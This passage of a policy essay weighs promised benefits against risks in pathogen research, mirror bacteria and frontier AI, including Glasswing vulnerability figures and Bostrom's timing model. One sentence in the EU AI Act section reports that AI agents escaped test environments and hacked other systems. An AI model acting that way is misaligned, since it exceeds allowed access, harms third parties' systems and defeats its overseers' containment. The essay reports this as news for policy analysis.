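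Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls for years, said that the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, objected that researchers do experiments because they cannot always predict the results. In 2001, for example, an Australian team accidentally made a deadlier mousepox virus. Under the new policy, scientists who get such an unexpected result must stop and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognize it, they and their institution can lose federal funding for up to five years.

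That penalty gives universities a reason to avoid any research close to what is banned. They could lose their grants by allowing a banned experiment, but lose little that anyone can see by blocking a valuable one. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, whose members have an interest in the funding, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research to detect, prevent, and treat illness."

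Strict rules may still be justified when stopping several harmless projects also prevents one experiment that has even a small chance of starting a pandemic. This argument is weakest for the antibody studies, because stopping them prevents no accidents.

### Did anyone check the benefits afterwards?

GAO made the most direct official attempt to find out what the research had achieved. It searched for literature published from 2019 to 2024 and found eleven relevant sources, including seven commentaries and only two research articles. It also reviewed several policy reports and interviewed eight experts. Seven agreed that the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of them considered the advances only incremental. The experts split four to four on whether the research had helped produce vaccines or treatments.

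One expert who said the disputed research had helped gave the example of growing the COVID-19 virus quickly in cells to test whether a vaccine worked. An opponent replied that developers make vaccines against threats found in nature, and that nobody can know whether a dangerous mutation made in a laboratory will ever appear there. They were partly talking about different things, because GAO had defined the research broadly enough to include a vaccine designed to spread by itself among wild animals. Its experts who agreed about the facts could therefore still disagree about what counted as a success.

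Its account of bat coronaviruses shows how hard it is to credit a benefit to a particular experiment. In 2013 researchers isolated a natural virus from a horseshoe bat and showed that it could infect human cells. In 2015 another team built a hybrid virus and showed that it could infect cells from human airways. Both teams warned that bat viruses might threaten people, but the work on the natural virus was already enough to support the basic warning. The hybrid experiment added information about other bat viruses that nobody had managed to grow.

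GAO did not check whether the four reviewed projects had delivered the benefits their supporters promised. The 2026 policy requires institutions to check every year that approved projects are following their safety plans, and agencies to report on how the system is working, but it does not require anyone to compare the benefits in the original assessment with the results. Reviewers will therefore find it hard to build the kind of record that Flyvbjerg and Bester recommend for correcting optimistic forecasts.

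### DEEP VZN

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) faced a similar problem with a program that included no plans to alter viruses. In October 2021 it announced DEEP VZN, a five-year project worth up to $125 million. Teams led by Washington State University would collect samples from wild animals in several countries, and expected to find 8,000 to 12,000 unknown viruses. They would then identify which ones might threaten people, so that governments could prevent or prepare for outbreaks.

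The benefit depended on scientists finding the right virus among thousands, recognizing the danger, and persuading someone to act before the virus made anybody sick. An earlier USAID project, PREDICT, had found hundreds of new viruses over a decade but had not warned of the one that caused COVID-19. In 2018 the virologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen had argued in *Nature* that the money would be better spent on watching for new infections in people. That would detect a threat later, but it would detect only viruses that had already passed from animals to people.

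The project also carried two kinds of risk. Field workers could catch a virus from an animal or bring one back to a crowded city. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more worried that scientists would succeed in identifying a virus capable of causing a pandemic and publish its genome. Many people with the right training could then make and use a virus that might otherwise never have left its cave.

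USAID ended DEEP VZN in 2023, as the journalist David Willman reported in the *BMJ* that September. The agency gave little public explanation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the risk of an accident, the risk of misuse or doubts about the benefit most influenced officials.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Nobody has built one, and in 2024 experts thought it would take at least a decade.

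In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria, unless strong new evidence showed they would be safe. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might evade all of them, infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with little to stop it. Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell but gave up the project.

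The promised benefits of mirror bacteria were plausible. The body's enzymes break down mirror-image drugs slowly, so the drugs could last longer, and mirror bacteria might produce them cheaply. But chemists can already make many mirror molecules without a living mirror cell, so the scientists recommended that research on the molecules continue. Most of the benefit could be had without creating mirror bacteria, and forgoing them would mainly mean losing a potentially cheaper way to manufacture the drugs.

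It probably helped that no company sold mirror bacteria, no large laboratory depended on them, and no one had yet built a large program around the idea. Only a few researchers had much to lose, and several of them signed the warning.

The 2026 policy bars federal funding for certain work, including the creation of mirror organisms. Huxiu reports that no government had yet passed a law against such research, and that some scientists considered a ban premature. Part of the difficulty is deciding where research should stop, because a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would make mirror drugs easier to produce but would also be a large step toward a living mirror cell.

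## 2023 to 2026: Benefits promised for frontier AI and their place in oversight

Few scientists had much to lose from a halt to work on mirror bacteria, but frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) already had paying customers and large investors when governments began to regulate it. The heads of the leading companies promised an end to disease and scarcity, and some warned of catastrophe in the same essays.

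### Promises and their deadlines

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he guessed that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* notes that this would include cures for most diseases.

Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, has driven perhaps half of all progress in biology. He says that a small number of people make these discoveries, often years later than they could have. He concludes that a much larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as fast, and that AI could do the researchers' work. He doubts that AI could make them a hundred times as fast, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier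 ones.

The 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" arrives. Amodei describes it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought in 2024 that it might come as early as 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei expected it if current trends continued for another year or two. That would put the deadline between 2032 and 2038, but nobody can call the promise broken until people agree on when powerful AI arrived. Amodei also warned that everything in the first essay "could very easily be wrong".

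Drug approval is another difficulty. By Amodei's figures, a drug typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory process. At that pace, a drug would have to enter the process in the first two or three years of a ten-year period to reach patients by the end of it, and no drug that entered during a five-year period would reach them within that period. Amodei expects very effective drugs to pass much faster, as the COVID-19 vaccines did in nine months, so his forecast depends on regulators as well as on AI.

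Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave more definite dates in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that systems that could "figure out novel insights" would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots that could do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. He also called "intelligence too cheap to meter" well within reach, echoing what AEC chairman Lewis Strauss had said about electricity in 1954.

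A year later, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, promised to speed up the economy and give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", an AI with broadly human-level abilities. They set no date for either. The only date they gave was March 2028, by which time they believed AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research. The public would benefit from that company milestone only if the research led to something useful.

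Demis Hassabis runs both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of it. In an April 2025 interview with CBS News, he said the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, and spoke of "radical abundance", meaning the elimination of scarcity. By February 2026 he was describing a 15-year timeline for such changes, according to Fortune (2026). Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* predicts that superintelligence will help people discover new drugs, but does not say when.

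| Promise | Made by | Due | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-designed drugs from Isomorphic in clinical trials | Hassabis, 2025 | End of 2025, later end of 2026 | Still heading toward trials in mid-November |
| AI that finds novel insights | Altman, June 2025 | 2026 | Delivered in mathematics |
| Robots that do real-world tasks | Altman, June 2025 | 2027 | Not yet due |
| AI doing much of OpenAI's research | Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | March 2028 | Not yet due |
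| The end of disease | Hassabis, April 2025 | About 2035 | Not yet due |
| 50 to 100 years of biology | Amodei, October 2024 | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Start date unclear |
| A personal AGI for everyone | Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | None | No agreed test |

The promise about Isomorphic's trials is the only one in the table whose original deadline has passed. In January 2026 Hassabis moved the deadline back a year, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that in May he said he "misspoke" and had meant preclinical work, which the company had begun. On 17 November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and said it was still moving its first programs "towards clinical trials".

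A one-year delay is ordinary in drug development and is weak evidence of whether the drugs will work. The funding is also weak evidence, because investors committed it before the company had tested a drug in a patient.

### What had arrived by the end of 2026

Altman's prediction about novel insights came true on time. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line.

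These results are strong examples of a counterfactual benefit, because mathematicians had worked on the problems for decades without solving them. They are also easy to recognize as benefits, since a correct proof doesn't need a clinical trial or customers. For the same reasons, they are weaker evidence about medicine, where Amodei himself expects experiments and poor data to limit what intelligence can do.

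AI has also become much cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. This supports Altman's claim about cheap intelligence, at least for a fixed level of ability. The effects on business are less clear. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37 percent of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit at all, no more than before. Profit is an incomplete measure, because competition can lead companies to pass savings on to customers, and company accounts don't record the benefit to a patient who gets useful advice from a chatbot. Still, if cheap AI were already transforming most firms, that share should have been rising.

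In medicine, the results are still pending. Insilico Medicine announced in September 2026 that it had given the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is usually the last and largest stage of testing before approval. The lead investigator expected approval to take three to four years if all went well. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) cites US Food and Drug Administration figures that only 25 to 30 percent of drugs move on from Phase 3. Too few AI-designed drugs have finished testing to show whether AI improves those odds.

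No drug discovered with AI had full FDA approval by October 2026, and some candidates had failed in trials. The closest to approval, zasocitinib, was due for a decision in early 2027, but people dispute whether it counts as discovered with AI, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Any count of AI's medical successes therefore depends on how much of the work AI must do for a drug to qualify.

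Anthropic may not have been the first to find its best-known biological result. The company said in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. In early October nobody knew what the enzymes did. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and Anthropic said it did not train Claude on users' conversations. If the Copenhagen team already had the result, the agents contributed little that was new, even if they copied nothing.

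Some of these benefits may also be achievable without frontier AI. Isomorphic and Insilico built systems for designing drugs. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, helped win a Nobel Prize, and it cannot write software or hack computer systems. If tools like these can find most of the new medicines, the promise of cures is a weak reason to accept the risks of general-purpose models.

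Amodei replies that better data analysis was never the main promise. He calls AlphaFold a narrow tool and expects the large gains to come from AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including planning experiments and directing laboratory robots. Such a system could presumably also help someone make a weapon, so the benefit and the danger would be hard to separate. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether the large gains will come from general or specialized AI. Specialized tools have contributed to the AI-discovered drugs furthest along in testing, while the mathematical proofs came from the frontier companies' models.

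### Project Glasswing: counting a protective benefit

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source groups access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic hoped the recipients would fix the flaws before attackers found them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic and twelve technology partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, and about 150 more organizations later joined.

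Glasswing protects people from a danger that models like Mythos increase. Amodei wrote that Mythos "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and showed that frontier models pose real risks to banks and infrastructure. An early start for defenders is a clear gain if attackers would soon have had such models whatever Anthropic did. But if Anthropic's work helped attackers get them sooner, part of that gain only offsets harm the company helped to cause.

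Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures for the part of the work that concerns open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Claude models list suspected flaws. Six outside security firms check some of them and write reports for the *maintainers*, the people who look after each project and can fix the flaws. Anthropic sends other reports to maintainers without an outside check. The figures below are totals on 2 November from Anthropic (2026), except for the last row, which comes from a separate public ledger of individual findings.

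| Figure | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Suspected flaws, before anyone checks them |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside firms examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Flaws that the firms judged to be real |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after an outside review and 3,225 sent directly |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that maintainers answered |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers released a fix |
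| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 | Ledger entries with that status |

The last figure became the best known. In a review for VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security researcher Patrick Garrity called 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings a "staggering failure". Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported the rest of Garrity's count: another 4,866 ledger entries were flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 193 awaited a report, 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

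The 217 and the 4,866 add up to 5,083, almost exactly Anthropic's total for all reports, so the 4,866 are mostly a backlog and should not be counted as a further success. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared the two sets of figures and found that the 217 were only part of the 629 flaws with a released fix. The other 412 fixed flaws are probably among the 4,866. Anthropic reveals the details of a flaw only after a waiting period, which may explain why the ledger lags behind.

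Garrity's ratio of 217 to 37,966, or 0.6 percent, compares an incomplete count of fixes with a list of unchecked suspicions. Dividing the 629 fixes by the 5,087 reports is fairer and gives about 12 percent. The same calculation for 22 May gives 6 percent, from 97 fixes and 1,596 reports (Coopersmith 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Fixes were slowly catching up, but seven months after the program began, about seven in eight of the reported flaws had no known fix.

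Garrity also took the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a second copy of one of Anthropic's own findings. Findings that others already knew about count as withdrawn, and there were far fewer of those than duplicates. The duplicates show that Anthropic overcounted its discoveries, which is why it lowered some of its totals in November, but they do not show that the discoveries were unnecessary.

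Anthropic's most favorable figure, that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings were real, also needs careful reading. It covers only the sixth of the candidates that outside firms examined, and it includes flaws that the maintainers do not plan to fix. Reports that skip this review can be much worse. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 published, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor, and nine awaited a decision. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings as critical or high severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

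Every false alarm takes up a maintainer's time, and many maintainers are volunteers. In October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for them. It acknowledges that human review is the slowest step. When a model finds flaws faster than people can check and repair them, the protection it provides is limited by how many they can fix.

Counting fixes does not show how many attacks they prevented. Garrity traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. He took this as a sign that the flaws mattered less than Anthropic had implied. But a program that got flaws fixed before attackers noticed them would also produce a low number.

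The public figures also leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products and fixed privately. These fixes could be the largest part of the benefit, but outsiders cannot check this. In June, security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details, and disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). If he is right about Mythos, defenders could have had much of the benefit from models that were already available. VulnCheck and Anthropic both have products to sell, so neither is a neutral judge. An independent estimate would require information about how serious the repaired flaws were and how soon someone else would have found them.

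### How benefits enter the rules

The companies' safety policies differ on whether a benefit can offset a risk. When Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, it wrote that its response to a dangerous capability should take into account the overall balance of benefits and risks, but it did not say what evidence of benefit would be enough. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 instead requires the company to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases a highly capable model. OpenAI's leaders make the decision with advice from an internal group.

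OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. This is a counterfactual view of harm, in which a second dangerous model may add little to the danger from the first. But several companies could each use this argument to justify lowering their safeguards to match the least careful among them.

Anthropic has a similar policy, and Amodei says the company learned from it that fixed lists of requirements work badly, because some of the least important rules could take up 95 percent of the effort while serious risks were missing from the list. This is a good argument for flexibility, but flexibility also leaves more to the judgment of a company that wants to sell the model.

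The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", with no exception for beneficial models. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to go ahead only if they find these risks acceptable. The company makes that judgment first, and the European Commission can examine it. A company that expects its model to cure diseases may well accept more risk, even if it never compares the risks and benefits in writing.

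The Act also takes benefits into account by exempting some research. It does not apply to AI that developers build and use solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a model goes on the market. The second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. These clauses work like a peaceful-purpose exemption, so nobody has to show that a particular experiment is worth its risk.

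The limits of the exemption became important in 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that such tests are research, so the law does not cover them. The opposing argument is that the duty to reduce systemic risks explicitly includes risks from a model's development, and that an agent attacking someone else's computer is no longer confined to a research setting. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies.

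By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to a comparison by the news site Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. All three would let officials judge whether a model is too dangerous, which is now mainly up to the developers. But the Commerce Department also exists to promote American business, so the regulator would work alongside officials with that job.

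Amodei's June 2026 essay outlines a plan of this kind in more detail. Outside testers would examine the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei compares AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, but bases his plan on the Federal Aviation Administration. A drug company must show that its product works before selling it, while an aircraft maker has to show only that a plane is safe. Airlines then decide whether the plane is useful. Under a similar system, an AI developer would not have to prove that its model had any benefit, and promising a cure would not excuse a failed test.

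### Benefit arguments in lobbying

Opponents of AI regulation have often cited the technology's expected benefits. The investor Marc Andreessen claimed in 2023 that slowing AI would cost lives. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, citing among other concerns that it might hold back innovation that served the public good. None of them had to show which benefits would be delayed, or for how long.

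Some supporters of regulation also cite AI's benefits. Amodei, who had mixed feelings about SB 1047, now argues that binding safety rules would let people share in those benefits sooner. He attributes public worry about AI to real risks and rejects the view, which he says is popular in the industry, that AI mainly needs better marketing. Anthropic has promised substantial funding for its proposals on testing models and on job losses.

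In the same essay, Amodei asks for looser rules on the products of AI. He wants drug regulators to prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests and to avoid "excessive skepticism" about treatments that seem to work very well. He adds that nobody wants a crop of "snake-oil drugs" and that regulators should adopt the new methods only once they work. The request is reasonable on those terms, but his case for urgency depends mostly on his own forecast of how many good drugs AI will produce.

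In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The draft was weaker than the essay in one respect. According to The Next Web, it would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version that makes its own products hard to block. Safety advocates objected to the court requirement and to a passage that would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic agreed to rewrite that passage.

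OpenAI and Anthropic disagree most sharply about automated AI research. Altman and Pachocki make it their first goal, partly because they believe people will need AI's help to make enough progress on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Amodei lists the same capability among the four risks that should be able to stop a release. Both positions can be right, since a system that speeds up safety research could also speed up work on more dangerous models. Altman and Pachocki want an international body that could slow frontier development when safety work falls behind, but they do not say how anyone would measure that.

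## What the earlier programs suggest for judging AI benefit arguments

Nobody can check a promise about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, against a record of finished projects. The planners of 1958 had the same problem with nuclear harbors. People who argue about AI policy often use nuclear history instead, and whether that is fair depends on which lessons they draw from it.

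### How far the nuclear comparison holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. They cover the early control of a new technology, international security, treaties and institutions, and domestic safety rules. Hatz found that the most useful comparisons do not require AI and nuclear weapons to be alike, though critics often object that the two are too different to compare. Researchers borrow concepts for describing rivalry between states, look for policies that failed, and use bold proposals from the 1940s to get a hearing for bold proposals now. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear technology because it expected the plan to lock in American dominance. An AI treaty that would freeze one country's lead could be rejected for the same reason.

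None of those four subjects covers how promises of civilian benefits affect decisions about risk. Lessons about promises may carry over more easily than treaty designs, because in both fields promoters made large claims and officials had to act before anyone could test them. But some differences between the two technologies change how much weight a promise deserves.

Hundreds of millions of people already use AI, whereas Plowshare never sold a product, so AI's present benefits are less speculative than those of a nuclear harbor. But present use is weaker evidence about the benefits of the next model. Someone who gets good medical advice from a chatbot today will still have it if developers delay a more dangerous successor, so a decision about the successor should count only the good it would add.

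Private investors pay for most frontier AI, and they lose their money if nobody wants the product. The federal government paid for most of Plowshare, although companies covered most of the cost of two gas tests. Private funding is a useful check on whether people want a technology but a poor one on harm, because investors do not pay for most of the damage to people who never bought the product. It also gives a company its own reason to exaggerate the benefits.

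AI is also useful for many purposes. Officials who turned down the Alaskan harbor gave up only a harbor, but a ban on general-purpose models would stop thousands of uses, including some that nobody has thought of yet. A broad restriction on AI would therefore sacrifice more benefits than a broad restriction on nuclear explosives did. This generality also makes promises harder to test, since a promoter whose claim about cancer fails can move on to energy or education. Chariot's promoters did something similar when they stopped promising a harbor for coal and began promising knowledge for building future harbors.

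### Technologies that kept their promises

Historians and reporters have studied Plowshare, the Soviet explosions and Biopreparat largely because these programs disappointed people, contaminated land or were used to deceive other governments. Anyone who looked only at such programs would conclude that promised benefits rarely arrive. Genetic engineering and nuclear medicine are useful checks on that conclusion, because both involved real or feared dangers and largely delivered the promised benefits.

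In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might spread cancer. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They recommended that most of the work resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger, and that the riskiest experiments wait. The NIH issued similar rules in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety grew.

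The feared epidemics never came. By 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria, and American regulators approved it in 1982. Patients already had insulin from pigs and cattle, so for many of them the new version was only a modest improvement. Children who needed growth hormone gained much more. Doctors had been extracting the hormone from the glands of corpses, and in 1985 they learned that it had given some patients a fatal brain disease. Later that year, regulators approved a version made in bacteria.

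This history is evidence against a simple rule that an agency promoting a technology cannot regulate it. The NIH funded much of the research and wrote the rules, much as the AEC had with Plowshare. But scientists had raised the alarm themselves, and outsiders could intervene. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments for several months while a panel of residents examined them. The success was incomplete, though. Asilomar's organizers kept biological weapons off the agenda, and Biopreparat later used genetic engineering for weapons.

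Nuclear medicine is an even closer comparison, because the AEC itself promoted it. A government reactor in Tennessee began supplying radioactive isotopes to researchers in 1946, and the AEC took over the program the next year. Eisenhower promised atomic medicine in 1953, and doctors now treat thyroid disease with radioactive iodine and use other isotopes in tens of millions of scans a year. Plowshare's scientists also promised to produce isotopes with underground explosions like Gnome, but reactors supplied them without a bomb. The reactors still carried a weapons risk. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor, and for decades companies produced the main isotope for scans from uranium enriched enough for a weapon.

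In both fields the benefits came in small steps that doctors could test on patients, and a failure at one step did not commit anyone to the next. Bacteria could make insulin without carrying tumor genes. But these successes are famous, so they are a selected sample too. Nobody seems to have compiled a full list of dangerous technologies and the benefits promised for them. Without one, the failures can show how benefit arguments go wrong but not how often. The best figures on frequency are still those Flyvbjerg and Bester compiled for ordinary public works.

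### Can safer AI bring most of the benefit?

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the benefits of AI can largely be separated from its worst dangers. He heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he attributes the danger to systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. "Tool AI" lacks at least one of these properties or has it only to a limited degree. Aguirre would give such tools to doctors, chemists and biologists, and thinks that people "may lose surprisingly little" by going no further than tool AI. Cures would take longer, which he calls "a real cost".

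Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the same institute, makes a narrower argument about cancer. She holds that the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives delay cures more than any lack of intelligence does, according to the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026) summarizes her case that AI cannot analyze patient data nobody collected and that a treatment is of limited use to people it would bankrupt. She also points to AI that already helps with cancer. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) adds a technical reason to prefer narrow systems. A system that concentrates on one task can usually improve more at it than one that must spend computing power on unrelated tasks.

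Amodei's reply, that the large gains need AI that does a biologist's whole job, is a stronger answer to Javorsky than it may seem. If slow experiments and missing data are the obstacle, AI that runs its own experiments might reduce it, while a program that only analyzes existing data could not. Javorsky's argument also weakens the promise of quick cures more than it supports narrow tools, because if a lack of intelligence isn't what holds medicine back, neither general AI nor narrow tools will help much.

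The same ambiguity affects a remark by David Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly. In March 2026 he found AI "not particularly good" at solving problems in biology or chemistry (Angelo, 2026, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*). His remark is a reason to doubt promises of imminent cures, but also to doubt that the tools of early 2026 were enough. Models have improved a lot since then, most visibly in mathematics.

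A narrow system can also be dangerous. A program that could only design viruses would be very dangerous, while a general model that answers questions but cannot act may be fairly safe. Anyone who claims that an AI system's benefits can be separated from its dangers therefore has to say which danger they mean. If the danger is loss of control, developers might keep most of the benefit by limiting how much a system can do on its own. If the danger is hacking, the two are inseparable, because defenders need the same ability to find flaws in software that attackers would use, as Project Glasswing showed. Developers can then only choose who gets to use that ability and when.

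For these reasons, it makes more sense to ask about the benefits of each use of AI than about those of AI as a whole. In the Soviet explosives program, for example, the benefits differed between the reservoirs and the seismic surveys. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, recommends that agencies choose a narrow tool whenever they have the data, methods and expertise to build one, but acknowledges that in many cases they will not.

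### What a year of delay costs

Aguirre's "real cost" is the time that people would spend waiting for cures. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives it the most weight. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who did much to draw attention to the risk of human extinction from AI. He compares superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because 170,000 people die every day without it. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Building it raises life expectancy if

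(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years instead, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

This compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Few critics face that choice, since most want to wait for better safety work. Bostrom's next model finds the best time to wait:

waiting time = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

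Here p is today's risk of catastrophe, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after success. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a 50 percent risk justifies waiting 9.4 years and a 20 percent risk justifies waiting eight months. A 5 percent risk justifies no wait, even though it means an expected 400 million deaths.

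#### The break-even sum

A simpler calculation makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. Suppose that a year's delay forgoes 6 million lives, about a tenth of the 62 million people who die each year, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. The delay breaks even when it reduces the chance of catastrophe by

6 million ÷ 8,000 million = 0.00075, or 0.075 percentage points

This calculation counts every life equally, regardless of age. It assumes that AI would certainly save 6 million people a year from the day it was ready, that a delay would only move that day back, and that waiting would do no other harm. It gives no weight to future generations. The table changes one assumption at a time.

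| Assumption changed | Reduction in risk needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.075 |
| AI would prevent all 62 million deaths a year | 0.78 |
| The promise has a one-in-four chance of coming true | 0.019 |
| Safer tools would save four-fifths of the same people | 0.015 |
| The catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity | 0.75 |
| Ten future people count for every person alive now | 0.007 |
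| Waiting adds 0.1 points to other risks of the same size | 0.175 |

Under Bostrom's assumptions, counting years of life instead of lives raises the figure, because he expects each person saved to gain more than a thousand years. It would usually lower the figure, because people who die of disease are older on average than the population as a whole. Under his model, with a starting risk of 5 to 20 percent, delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by about 2 percentage points a year.

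That figure is high partly because the model simplifies by giving everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. With the real number, the required reduction falls to about 0.6 points. The difference matters most for short delays, since the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.

#### What the critics add

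Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. In the table, even a modest weight on future people reduces the break-even figure tenfold. Bostrom states the restriction openly and says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Haggstrom replies that the choice of what to calculate and publish still has consequences, because policymakers may take the answer literally.

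Haggstrom also doubts that most people would accept a sizable chance of everyone's death in exchange for a very long life. He wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. The villagers of Point Hope made much the same demand about a far smaller risk. But people with fatal illnesses have not consented to a delay either, and Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early start. The need for consent is a good reason to let more people take part in the decision, but it does not show what they would decide.

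The pseudonymous commenter DaystarEld points out that Bostrom also never estimates how likely medicine is to slow aging soon without superintelligence, though he accepts that a wait of as long as 50 years might make sense if it could. His argument therefore leaves out much of B_alt in the net-value expression. Every year of life that ordinary medicine or narrower AI can add reduces the loss from waiting.

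#### Would a delay reduce the risk?

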